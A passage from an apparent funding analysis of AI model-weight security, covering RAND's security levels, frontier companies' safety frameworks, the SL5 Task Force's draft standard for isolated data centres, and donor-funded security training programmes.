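Experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation by a given class of attacker could succeed with it against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. The published scores are rough averages that exclude opinions contradicted by known cases. Any score above 1 counted as feasible. The researchers placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. Eight of the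 38 methods were feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that had worried only about criminals might have had no plan for those methods.

Under the resulting lists, a company at SL3 needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of its staff, whichever is larger. At SL4 it needs a team of about 100. The company also needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

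One of the SL3 options makes the weights slow to steal by limiting how much data can leave the server that holds them. Researchers may run any code they like on the server, but each can take out only a set amount of data, for example 1 gigabyte a month. A thief who took over one researcher's account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a 1-terabyte model. The actual protection is weaker because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. RAND therefore advises companies to treat the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, which reduces the 83 years to about eight. At that size, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts in RAND's example could copy the model in two months. The limit therefore helps much more against one corrupt employee than against an intruder who has taken over the whole system.

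The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed so much about the top two levels that the published lists are best read as a compromise. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company's promise to meet SL4 is therefore less exact than it sounds. RAND wrote that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

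The researchers judged SL5 impossible at the time, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND wrote that measures against the strongest attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", which would be 2029 counting from publication. RAND offered the five years only as an example, without a calculation behind it, though people often repeat it as a forecast. RAND also said it was unclear whether the work would happen at all unless somebody asked for it, which is more useful for a donor to know.

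### Who paid for the report

RAND credits "gifts from RAND supporters" but doesn't name the supporters. The obvious candidate is Open Philanthropy, which made several large gifts to RAND around that time. The first was $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The second was $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures lists another $2.5 million in April 2024, for a total of $18.5 million before the final report. Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' lists show three more gifts after publication, starting with $5 million, apparently in July 2024, then $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and $2.5 million in May 2025. The six gifts total $32 million.

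RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he saw fit. Open Philanthropy explained that it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House. He used the 2023 gifts for a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies, and a fund for research that policymakers need on emerging technology and security. The funders' descriptions of the gifts made before publication don't mention a study of model weights, though one would fit the research fund's purpose well.

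Coefficient Giving later came closer to claiming credit for the report in its 2025 appeal for more funders, where it listed its support for RAND's "comprehensive threat modeling for model weight security" among its successes. That description fits *Securing AI Model Weights* very well, although Coefficient Giving named no report or sum. Another clue is in the acknowledgements, where RAND's researchers include Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, in a list of people they thank for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

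Tax filings also make the inference plausible. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of US filings, shows $50.0 million in grants to RAND from 2020 to 2024, of which $39.3 million came from Good Ventures. The next largest donor listed gave about $3 million. The filings cover grantmaking organisations but not individuals, who may also be among the "supporters".

Open Philanthropy's money therefore probably paid for at least part of the report. Nobody outside RAND and its funders can tell how large that part was or what the report cost. It must have cost much less than $18.5 million, because Matheny funded so much else with the same gifts.

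It is harder to judge whether RAND would have written the report anyway. RAND does most of its research under contract, and a government client might have ordered something similar. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and its partners published in April 2024, also tells organisations to protect model weights, but it has no scale that matches defences to attackers. A company could have produced such a scale, and several probably had internal versions. RAND's researchers argued that this wasn't enough, because one security team's peculiar view of the threats could have consequences far beyond the company. Without the gifts, a public scale would probably have appeared later, and it might have been worse.

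### Which promises use the levels

When RAND published its study, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) already tied security measures to what the companies' models could do. RAND's researchers noted that such policies had not yet set out concrete security plans, and offered their security levels as a rough blueprint.

Google DeepMind made the most direct use of the offer. Its Frontier Safety Framework has matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels since February 2025. The September 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. DeepMind adopted the goal of each level but not RAND's list of measures, so it can decide for itself what SL3 requires.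 SL2 is also a modest goal, because RAND's researchers left insiders out of that level, although they called them one of the biggest risks to a system protected at SL2. Google's security may well be better than this, since the company has spent years defending itself against state hackers.

Anthropic cited the report but did not adopt its security levels. In the October 2024 version of its policy, the company listed *Securing AI Model Weights* among the guidance it would follow where appropriate, but based its commitments on its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, which makes it close to RAND's SL3. The company's more recent *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers tampering with models as well as theft, whereas RAND's 2024 levels cover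 only theft.

OpenAI's framework does not use RAND's numbered security levels. The April 2025 version sets its own "High" and "Critical" standards, so outsiders will find it hard to compare OpenAI's promise with DeepMind's unless both companies use a common scale.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nearly made SL3 a common minimum. A March 2025 draft named the level, but the final text of July 2025 has each company define its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Those are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3, so the substance is mostly the same, but a company can more easily argue about whether it has met a goal it wrote itself.

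The report's clearest influence is on other proposals. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name and goal from RAND's top security level, and Nevo's essay for IFP proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo was building on his own work, however, and none of these texts protects any weights until a company or a government pays for the measures.

### Whether companies bought anything because of it

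The best candidates for security measures influenced by RAND's study are Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic announced them when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Because the weights are so large, the limits are meant to make them slow to steal. RAND had recommended the same measure a year earlier.

But RAND may have got the idea from the companies. The experts it thanks include Jason Clinton, then head of security at Anthropic, and Vijay Bolina, who had the same job at Google DeepMind. Senior security staff at the companies were also the largest group of interviewees. If Anthropic was already planning the control, its staff may have suggested it to RAND, and the report then recorded good practice instead of causing it. Many of the experts also understood that companies already had many of the measures in place, especially at the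 lower levels. An outsider who judges the report's effect by checking a company's controls against RAND's list will therefore overestimate it.

RAND's list of urgent steps allows a better test, because the researchers wrote in 2024 that frontier organisations had *not* fully carried them out. There were eight:

1. write a security plan focused on theft of the weights
2. keep all copies on a few monitored systems
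3. cut the number of people with access
4. harden the interfaces through which people use the model
5. set up programmes against insider threats
6. build several layers of defence
7. hire outside teams to attack the system as a serious adversary would
8. use confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data protected even while a chip is working on them

RAND thought most of these feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority. Yet almost two years later, in its security push of April 2026, Anthropic was still removing accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. This suggests that a report alone was not enough to get the work finished, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored the advice, since the company may have made earlier cuts and then grown quickly.

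About a year after RAND's report, the speaker in *Security*, a co-author of the draft SL5 standard, said the field was not on track to have even the option of SL5 when it might need it.

No frontier company appears to have said publicly that it bought a security control because of the report. But security teams rarely explain their budgets, and a manager could have used RAND's tables to win an internal argument without anyone outside hearing of it. Even a small effect could justify the money. By the estimate in the first section, 150 engineers cost Anthropic about $1.5 million a week. If the study cost $3 million, it would have moved as much money as it cost by leading one company to do two extra weeks of such work. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

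### Extending the method to research secrets

In July 2026 RAND applied the same method to algorithmic secrets. Its researchers identified 44 ways to steal them, again in nine categories, and defined five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker.

The main defence here is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete secret. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. At the third, a company formally classifies its secrets and separates the groups that know them. The top two levels may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel. Some of this might take years to prepare and need government help.

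RAND notes that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole 16 months' worth of progress in methods could match an older result with a quarter of the computing power. A company could therefore lose much of its lead even if its weights were perfectly guarded.

Compartmentalisation costs money and also slows research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. A donor can pay for analysis of the trade-off between security and speed, but only the company can decide to accept slower research.

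### Two rankings of what to do next

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to set priorities, and comes from some of the same people. It drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen people took part in a workshop, and seven others rated how difficult the proposals would be. The study contains one ranking by importance and another by cost-effectiveness, and only one entry appears in the top six of both.

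| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | A hub for trusted security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response frameworks and playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | A risk management framework for AI agents |
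| 5 | Research on AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI systems attacking their own hosts |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and AI companies | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

Red-teaming here means hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A playbook is a plan written in advance for what to do after a break-in.

"Cost" in the second ranking means the effort and resources a project would need, not dollars. The raters judged it by the project's difficulty, so easy projects have a large advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give a deterrence strategy 5 for importance and 5 for difficulty, and a resource hub 3 for importance and 2 for difficulty. If the score is importance divided by difficulty, the strategy gets 1 and the hub gets 1.5, so the hub ranks higher even though the experts rated it less important.

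The exact order of the second ranking deserves little weight because there were only seven raters, and a few of them could have changed it. If three had given the hub a 5 for difficulty and the other four had kept to 2, its average difficulty would rise to about 3.3 and its score would fall to 0.9, below the strategy's. The study may have combined its ratings in another way, but a few raters can shift any average of seven opinions.

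A donor's costs also differ from those the experts had in mind. A deterrence strategy is hard because a government has to adopt it and carry it out, but a donor would pay only for the analysts who draft it, which may be cheap. The hub is easy enough that a security vendor or an AI company might build it without a grant. The ranking does not account for this, so a donor who funded the list from the top could end up paying for the projects most likely to happen anyway. Information sharing looks safer because it ranks high on both lists. Competing companies may also need an outsider to run it.

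Confidential computing, fourth for importance on the 2026 list, was already on RAND's urgent list in 2024. The special hardware module that RAND recommended for SL5 is eighth on the 2026 list, as something still to be developed. The experts evidently did not think the companies had finished the work. But the two studies are not independent, because Nevo and Lahav helped write both, and three people whom RAND thanked in 2024, including Bolina, co-wrote the second.

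The authors also have money at stake, which they disclose in some detail. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier companies and governments. Two of them, Lahav and Omer Nevo, founded the company and own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that Irregular could profit if people follow the study's advice on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the study's chapter on agents could enlarge its market.

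RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured the authors' businesses, a better safeguard than most policy papers have. The item ranked first for importance, a deterrence strategy, also would not obviously help Irregular's sales. However, the item ranked second for cost-effectiveness is a specification for the kind of work Irregular sells. It may deserve that rank, since RAND's 2024 report also recommended outside red-teaming, but Lahav was an author of that report too, as Irregular advertises in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

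People who understand frontier security well enough to rank these projects often sell security themselves, so some conflict of interest is hard to avoid. Before spending millions based on such a ranking, a donor could pay for a larger panel in which sellers advise but don't score. The donor could also ask the panel what each project would cost in dollars and who would pay for it if the donor didn't.

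## Standards and prototypes: the Security Level 5 Task Force

RAND's researchers named Security Level 5 in 2024 but did not write a standard for it. The SL5 Task Force is trying to write one. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that brings together technologists and national security officials, and it published a first draft a year later. Like the RAND report, a standard is a shared good, but it should be detailed enough that a company can use it to decide what to order from a builder or a chip maker.

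### The people, the money and the legal form

Lisa Thiergart, the speaker in *Security*, led the task force with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner. In May 2025 she said it had about 40 people. By the time of the draft, the technical track alone had about 100, including security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data centre operators. A second track of senior security people advises on direction.

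The draft thanks 19 people by name. They include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy head of security; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Five of the 19 worked at a frontier company at the time, four of them at Anthropic. None of the 19 then worked at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the list was unfinished and includes only people who wished to be named.

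The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* names Coefficient Giving as the task force's supporter but gives no sum. IST's project page lists six people, including Reiner, who also runs the rest of the institute. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost roughly $1.5 million a year, plus workshops. The participants' employers also contributed. If each of 100 participants gave five days at an assumed $2,000 a day, their employers contributed another $1 million in staff time.

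Several other funders of AI safety work gave to IST in 2025, including Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Future of Life Institute. Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Meta also gave. But IST also works on ransomware in schools and the water supply of hospitals, and its donor list does not connect gifts to projects, so these gifts may not have gone to the task force. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants for AI research, may be another funder. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* lists the task force under "AI for Security" for 2026 but does not mention a grant. Thiergart has advised Foresight on grants.

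The task force's current legal form is unclear. IST describes it as a project inside a charity and says it "incubated" the task force, a word that usually implies a later departure. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Thiergart as the chief executive of Security Level 5, an "AI Security Tech Lab" that she founded after her time at IST. IST's site still lists her as a senior director. Most likely, the group has left IST or is leaving it, but it is unclear from the profile whether the new body is a charity or a company.

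A donor should find out whether Security Level 5 is a nonprofit or a company before giving more. A company that both writes the standard and sells the parts would have a reason to require those parts, and a grant to it might help its investors as well as the public. There is no evidence that this has happened. The question of a conflict of interest will come up even if Security Level 5 is a nonprofit, because the group plans to design custom hardware where necessary and expects its prototype work to produce new organisations.

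### What the draft asks a company to build

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research, which would get more value from running a model internally than from renting it to customers. The design depends on internal use, since much of it would be unworkable for a public chatbot.

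#### Additions to an existing catalogue

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many entries contain blanks for organisations to fill in. One, for example, calls for pairs of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, to stop intruders from following employees inside. The SL5 draft specifies every entrance and exit of the secure area. Elsewhere, it adds guidance to an entry without changing the original text.

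The task force gives three good reasons for this format. High-security organisations already rely on the catalogue, companies that follow it have less to learn, and readers can see at once what SL5 adds. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also recommends starting from the NIST catalogue and documenting where AI hardware needs something different.

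Another possible advantage of the format is that an overlay could end up in contracts if NIST or a purchasing agency adopted it. Voluntary NIST publications often do, and *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, notes that some federal rules already require government contractors to follow SP 800-53.

Version 0.1 contains 43 controls in ten families. It is only part of the eventual standard, which will build on IL6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. Ten of the controls mostly require the company to follow NIST's existing guide to supply chain risk. The new material is largely about networks, chips, staff and the screening of incoming data.

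#### Why it starts with the slow items

The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so the draft begins with things a company can't buy quickly.

The draft's rules for buildings borrow from ICD 705, the standard for rooms in which US officials handle intelligence secrets. The secure areas, or "Red Zones", may have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. They must be shielded to stop electromagnetic signals from leaking out, because a capable spy can reconstruct information from those signals. Such shielding is much easier to put into a new building than into a finished one.

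Chips take years as well, because manufacturers must design security features into the silicon before production. An SL5 chip would decrypt the weights only inside itself and block access by the computer it is plugged into, even if an attacker controlled that computer. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on the main processor, and because vendors do not claim that commercial products withstand physical attacks.

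The third slow item is vetting. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a private version of the disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances, and people at the top two levels also go through interviews. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

#### Two layers of isolation

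The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. It may span several sites, including city offices, if each meets the building rules. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

This network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the weights of any model the company has decided to protect at SL5. The company trains, runs and closely studies these models inside the enclaves. Staff may not write and run code interactively there, and every program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. Researchers have more freedom in the outer network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments without access to the weights.

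#### The cap on outgoing data

The draft's last line of defence is a limit on how much data can leave an enclave per second. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if every alarm has failed. RAND suggested a similar limit for SL3, but for each researcher's account rather than the whole enclave.

The draft leaves the figure to each company, so the one used here is assumed. A 1-terabyte model consists of 8 trillion bits. Over a line that carries 1 megabit, or 1 million bits, per second, copying it takes

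8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds,

which is about 93 days. During that time the thief would use the entire line, and staff would presumably notice that nothing else was getting out. The thief would also still have to move the data from the outer network to the outside world.

A thief can extract a compressed copy faster. RAND advises companies to treat the model as ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the 93 days to about nine. Making the theft take a year would then require a limit of about 25,000 bits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. Extra copies of the model also weaken the limit. A thief who controlled five enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit line, could take a different fifth of the model from each and finish in under 19 days without any compression. A company therefore needs to set one limit for all copies combined.

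Whether such a line is fast enough depends on its use. At roughly six characters a word, 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of English every second, which is plenty for an internal research programme. The draft also suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. A chatbot serving a million people at once, each reading five words a second, needs about 240 megabits per second. At that rate the whole terabyte could leave in a little over nine hours. The cap protects a model only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and the draft states this assumption.

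The cap also hinders training one model at several sites, because no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the line must be carried on encrypted drives. A courier who takes out 1 terabyte a day moves 93 times as much data as the 1-megabit-per-second line, so the drives and the people who handle them would become obvious targets. The task force acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules and asks for better ideas.

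Limiting outgoing data also does nothing about incoming data. Companies train models on huge amounts of outside text and code, some of which an attacker may have poisoned. The draft requires companies to hold this data in a separate area and screen it, but states that current screening methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. SL5 protection against sabotage is therefore further away than SL5 protection against theft.

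### The option to switch

Few companies would accept these restrictions today, and the task force does not ask them to. It aims for "optionality", meaning a company could move to SL5 quickly if it decided to. The target time for that move is six months in the draft, three to six months on the Institute for Security and Technology's project page, and one to three months in its staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. Nevo's proposal for a national programme would give the government and industry the same kind of option.

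The idea responds to the competitive problem. Suppose a company learns that in a year it will have a model that a leading state badly wants. If the buildings and chips take three years, the company will be two years late. A company that has prepared and needs only six months can be ready six months early, with its researchers working at normal speed until then.

However, a published standard only describes how to acquire the option to switch. To have that option, a company must already own the shielded building, have ordered the right chips and have vetted enough people. It must pay most of the construction cost before deciding whether to switch, and it may never need what it paid for.

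The company must also be willing to use the option. Switching slows its research while its rivals carry on, and companies spend too little on security now for the same reason. The draft applies to models that pass thresholds the company sets for itself, so an executive who wants to postpone the slowdown can set the threshold higher. Google DeepMind and the task force already disagree about where it belongs. DeepMind's framework recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, while the task force treats that stage as the main reason for SL5.

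A six-month switch also gives spies time to act. A state that saw a company preparing to move its models might steal them before the move was finished, or might already have a recruit among the vetted staff. Switching in one month instead of six would therefore improve security as well as convenience.

### Whether someone else would have written it

Thiergart argued in her talk that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together. If she is right, no single company would have produced the standard, so the grant did not replace money a company had planned to spend.

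The need for coordination explains better than cost why no company did it. A chip maker is more likely to redesign a product for several customers who ask for the same features than for one, and engineers from rival companies may talk more freely at a neutral nonprofit than at a competitor's office. Cost alone can't be the reason, since Anthropic, at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, takes in $1.5 million about every twelve minutes. The attendance of senior security staff suggests that they wanted something their own companies had not provided, though they may only have wanted to monitor a document that could one day bind them.

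Companies do publish standards when they have something to sell. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the firm OPAQUE had released an open format that ties weights to particular machines. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. A vendor is likely to cover the part of the problem its product addresses, but it has less reason to write rules about walls, guards and background checks.

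The government is a more serious alternative author of standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST is working on them, according to its *Securing AI Data Center*. In July 2026 it published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which found that established standards and guidelines were still lacking. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to a separate effort.

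The task force was early, especially on the slow items, but a government standard was probably coming anyway. Without the grant, it would likely have come later and might have aimed lower than SL5. The grant's value depends on whether the early draft changes the official standard. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held that July is mildly encouraging. Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, in the same session where RAND and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented their frameworks. Her colleague Luis Cosio presented AI705, an adaptation of the intelligence agencies' building rules. But their presenting at the workshop does not mean that NIST endorsed their work, and the SL5 draft is not among the 50 entries in Guo and Tomlinson's reference list.

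Donors may also be displacing each other. In August 2026 RAND published two related designs, both partly funded by philanthropic gifts. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls, also adapted from SP 800-53, against 31 methods of attack. RAND expects that a company could implement the controls within six to twelve months. If most frontier companies are still somewhere between SL2 and SL3, their security teams will find that document more useful next year than the SL5 draft. The two efforts fit together reasonably well, since the SL3 document covers the near term and the SL5 draft covers the items that take years. A donor asked to fund a third effort should find out what it would add to these two.

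The other design, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), overlaps more. It describes SL5 buildings for running finished models, with one-way data links and components whose correctness engineers can prove mathematically. RAND's researchers judged SL5 impossible in 2024, but RAND now thinks such centres can be built with proven technology. However, the buildings would have fixed software and very limited connections, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The task force has the harder job of protecting a place where hundreds of researchers change the software every day.

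### What companies have done with it

No frontier company appears to have adopted the SL5 standard or promised to. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but they state that being named does not necessarily mean endorsing all of the draft's contents. A security chief's attendance at a workshop also does not commit the company to a new building.

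Calling this a failure would be premature. The draft is version 0.1, which is more a request for comments than a standard to comply with, and several of its open questions would stop a careful company from ordering anything. They include the size of the bandwidth cap and whether the weights need their own rack, room or building, a choice that greatly affects the cost.

The draft doesn't estimate that bill or oblige anyone to pay it. A donor can fund the specification for $1.5 million a year, but construction would cost far more than philanthropy can cover. In her talk, Thiergart suggested that governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach SL4 or SL5, which would be one way to get companies to pay for the construction.

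Staff vetting may be the weakest part of the design. The task force says private checks are inherently limited and that a company may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. State privacy rules in California and Illinois may prevent some of the monitoring the draft proposes. Many of the companies' best engineers are not US citizens, and Thiergart thinks official clearances are too slow for the industry in any case. The task force would also let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but it asks whether such a certificate means anything. An outside inspector would be an obvious improvement.

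#### The prototype

The task force is now trying to build a small prototype of an SL5 data centre. In MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a call for research fellows, it promised to do so "this year together with frontier AI labs". The work includes physically testing the components and measuring how much an isolated network slows researchers down. Simplify's *Security Level 5* lists the prototype as Project MoAT, with a size of 1 to 2 megawatts, but this is a job site's summary and not a strong source.

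The group does not seem to have published any results. The measurements of researchers' productivity would be the most useful, because they would help show whether a company would ever switch. A cautious chief executive might accept isolation if it cuts a team's output by 5 per cent, but if it cuts output by half, the option is nearly worthless without a law that binds every rival. In 2025 Thiergart was unsure whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5, and a working prototype could help answer that too.

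A prototype will be less informative about security itself. Frontier training sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and a mock-up may not show problems that arise only at that scale. Friendly testers can find bad doors and leaky shielding, but a building that survives their attacks might still fail against a leading intelligence service.

The risk of displacement is also higher here than with the standard. A frontier company that takes part gets engineering designs and practical experience it might otherwise have paid for. A donor could reasonably ask the companies to share the cost, and ask that their competitors also get the results.

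### Secure hardware for other purposes

Donors have paid for secure hardware outside the task force. Some of it could help meet the draft's requirements for chips, but most of it has a different main purpose.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund held a grant round for secure chips. A tamper-resistant processor alongside an AI chip would provide proof of how the owner was using the chip, or block forbidden uses. This would mainly help governments or companies check that others were keeping an agreement about AI development, with protection of weights as a by-product. An enclosure that stops an owner from tampering with the chip should also hinder a thief who has broken into the data centre. According to the draft, physical attack is the threat that commercial products don't address.

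Open Philanthropy gave $10.9 million to OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for working with private data, to work on secure enclaves. These are protected areas inside a processor, whereas the task force's weight enclaves are whole isolated networks. Secure enclaves let an outside evaluator test a model without receiving its weights, and can hide the evaluator's questions from the company. The grant therefore mainly supports oversight, though it also protects weights in one situation, when a company would otherwise have to hand over a copy or refuse the test.

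By the rough estimate above, $10.9 million would pay for the task force's core team for about seven years. Grant money would be poorly spent on improving the security features that cloud providers and chip makers already sell, since paying customers give those companies a reason to do that work. Resistance to physical attack has fewer buyers so far, so it is a better candidate for a grant.

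## Fellowships and training for security staff

Security standards only help if a company has engineers who can apply them, and experienced security engineers are scarce. Donors have therefore paid for courses, fellowships and conferences meant to bring more of them into AI. Employers then pay their salaries, so a successful programme can lead to years of security spending that donors don't have to fund. But donors may train people whom the companies would have hired anyway.

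### The case for training, and the vacancy behind it

Most of these programmes rest on an argument that Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, made in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019; GCR means global catastrophic risk). They feared that a thief would use stolen AI technology carelessly or make a race between developers more dangerous. They wanted people who already worried about such risks to train in security and join the teams defending leading AI projects. They added that a recruit should be better at the job than whoever would otherwise have had it, or should understand the risks better.

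Open Philanthropy's evidence for a shortage of security experts came from its own hiring. In February 2018 it began looking for a full-time expert to help its grantees, and 16 months later it still hadn't hired anyone. Senior people in the field told it that this was a seller's market. Good candidates could run large teams elsewhere for six- or seven-figure pay, while Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual job with little prestige. It also knew too little about security to judge applicants well, and worried that grantees would feel pressured to work with anyone it hired.

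Few of these obstacles apply to a frontier company in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay top salaries, advertise a job that other employers recognise, and have senior engineers interview the applicants. The failed search is therefore much better evidence of a shortage at nonprofits than at companies.

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risks could use 3 to 15 security experts in 2019. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would pass 75. If ordinary security jobs at AI companies count, demand grew faster than they expected, since Anthropic alone had a few dozen security staff by early 2024.

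One reader of the post replied that it had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation into security engineering at Google. Zabel and Muehlhauser had recommended this kind of training, at a large technology company or an intelligence agency. It costs donors nothing because the employer pays.

### What donors have paid for

Turning a newcomer into a security engineer takes a long time. Jason Clinton, who then led a security team at Google, described in *EA Infosec* (2023) how he had retrained general software engineers with an 18-month programme. He offered the first part, which covers theory, to outsiders as a free book club. It had 11 one-hour meetings over 22 weeks, each with an hour or two of reading, for a total of 22 to 33 hours per person. Clinton warned that the club alone was not enough for a career change and would be too hard for graduates with no experience of real systems.

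The courses that donors fund are also short. Good Ventures lists an Open Philanthropy grant to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a four-week AI security bootcamp with twenty places. This was probably the bootcamp advertised in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp (Aug 4–Aug 29)* (2025), which taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers and covered all their expenses. Open Philanthropy also paid for a student bootcamp (Good Ventures, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*) and a pilot scheme in Israel (Open Philanthropy, *Effective Altruism Israel information security talent development*). It has spent far more on policy fellowships. It put nearly $2.9 million into the 2022 cohort of its own technology policy fellowship and made a smaller grant for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University*).

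| Programme | Grant | Places | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security bootcamp, Conjecture | $223,134 | 20 | $11,157 |
| Security talent pilot, Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 | Not stated | |
| Student cybersecurity bootcamp, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $42,807 | Not stated | |
| Technology policy fellowship, 2022 cohort | $2,869,940 | 15 | $191,329 |
| Policy fellowship, Georgetown University | $246,564 | Not stated | |

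The two costs per place are not comparable, because a bootcamp place provides four weeks of teaching while the policy fellowship supports people in full-time work.

The second AI Security Bootcamp reversed the approach of the first. According to *Applications open*, it brought 10 to 12 security professionals with at least five years' experience to Singapore for a week in April 2026 and taught them about AI. The course covered theft of weights, poisoned models, sandbox design and the physical security of data centres. If Clinton is right about the 18 months, this is the better use of a short course, because a week is long enough to teach an experienced defender what is different about AI but too short to turn a researcher into a defender.

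The Heron AI Security Initiative also recruits experienced people. It launched with Open Philanthropy's support, and its head of cyber security helped lead the Singapore course. Its fellows work in small teams on research or open-source prototypes for four months, mostly remotely, for 8 to 30 hours a week. The listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship* lists stipends of $1,000 to $2,000 per stage, which suits someone keeping another job. The SL5 Task Force's stream at MATS asks for project leadership experience and at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering. It aims to produce founders and technical leads, and isn't meant for people unwilling to work in the San Francisco Bay Area afterwards.

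Some donors pay individuals while they change career direction. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks, typically pays around $100,000 for a year. By late 2024 it was shifting its career grants from beginners towards people in mid-career. One of its managers, Caleb Parikh, has also worked to build up the security field, and AI Security Forum's *Vegas ‘25 Schedule* lists him as the opening speaker.

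That forum is a series of conferences and offers no formal training. Its Las Vegas event in August 2025, held alongside the hacker conference DEF CON, was expected to draw about 200 people. The first Washington forum, the same year, drew about 150, including staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and several government departments. Clinton, by then Anthropic's head of security, was scheduled to explain in Las Vegas how the company had reached its ASL-3 standard. A security chief at another company could have copied something from that talk the following week, changing the company's controls sooner than training a graduate would.

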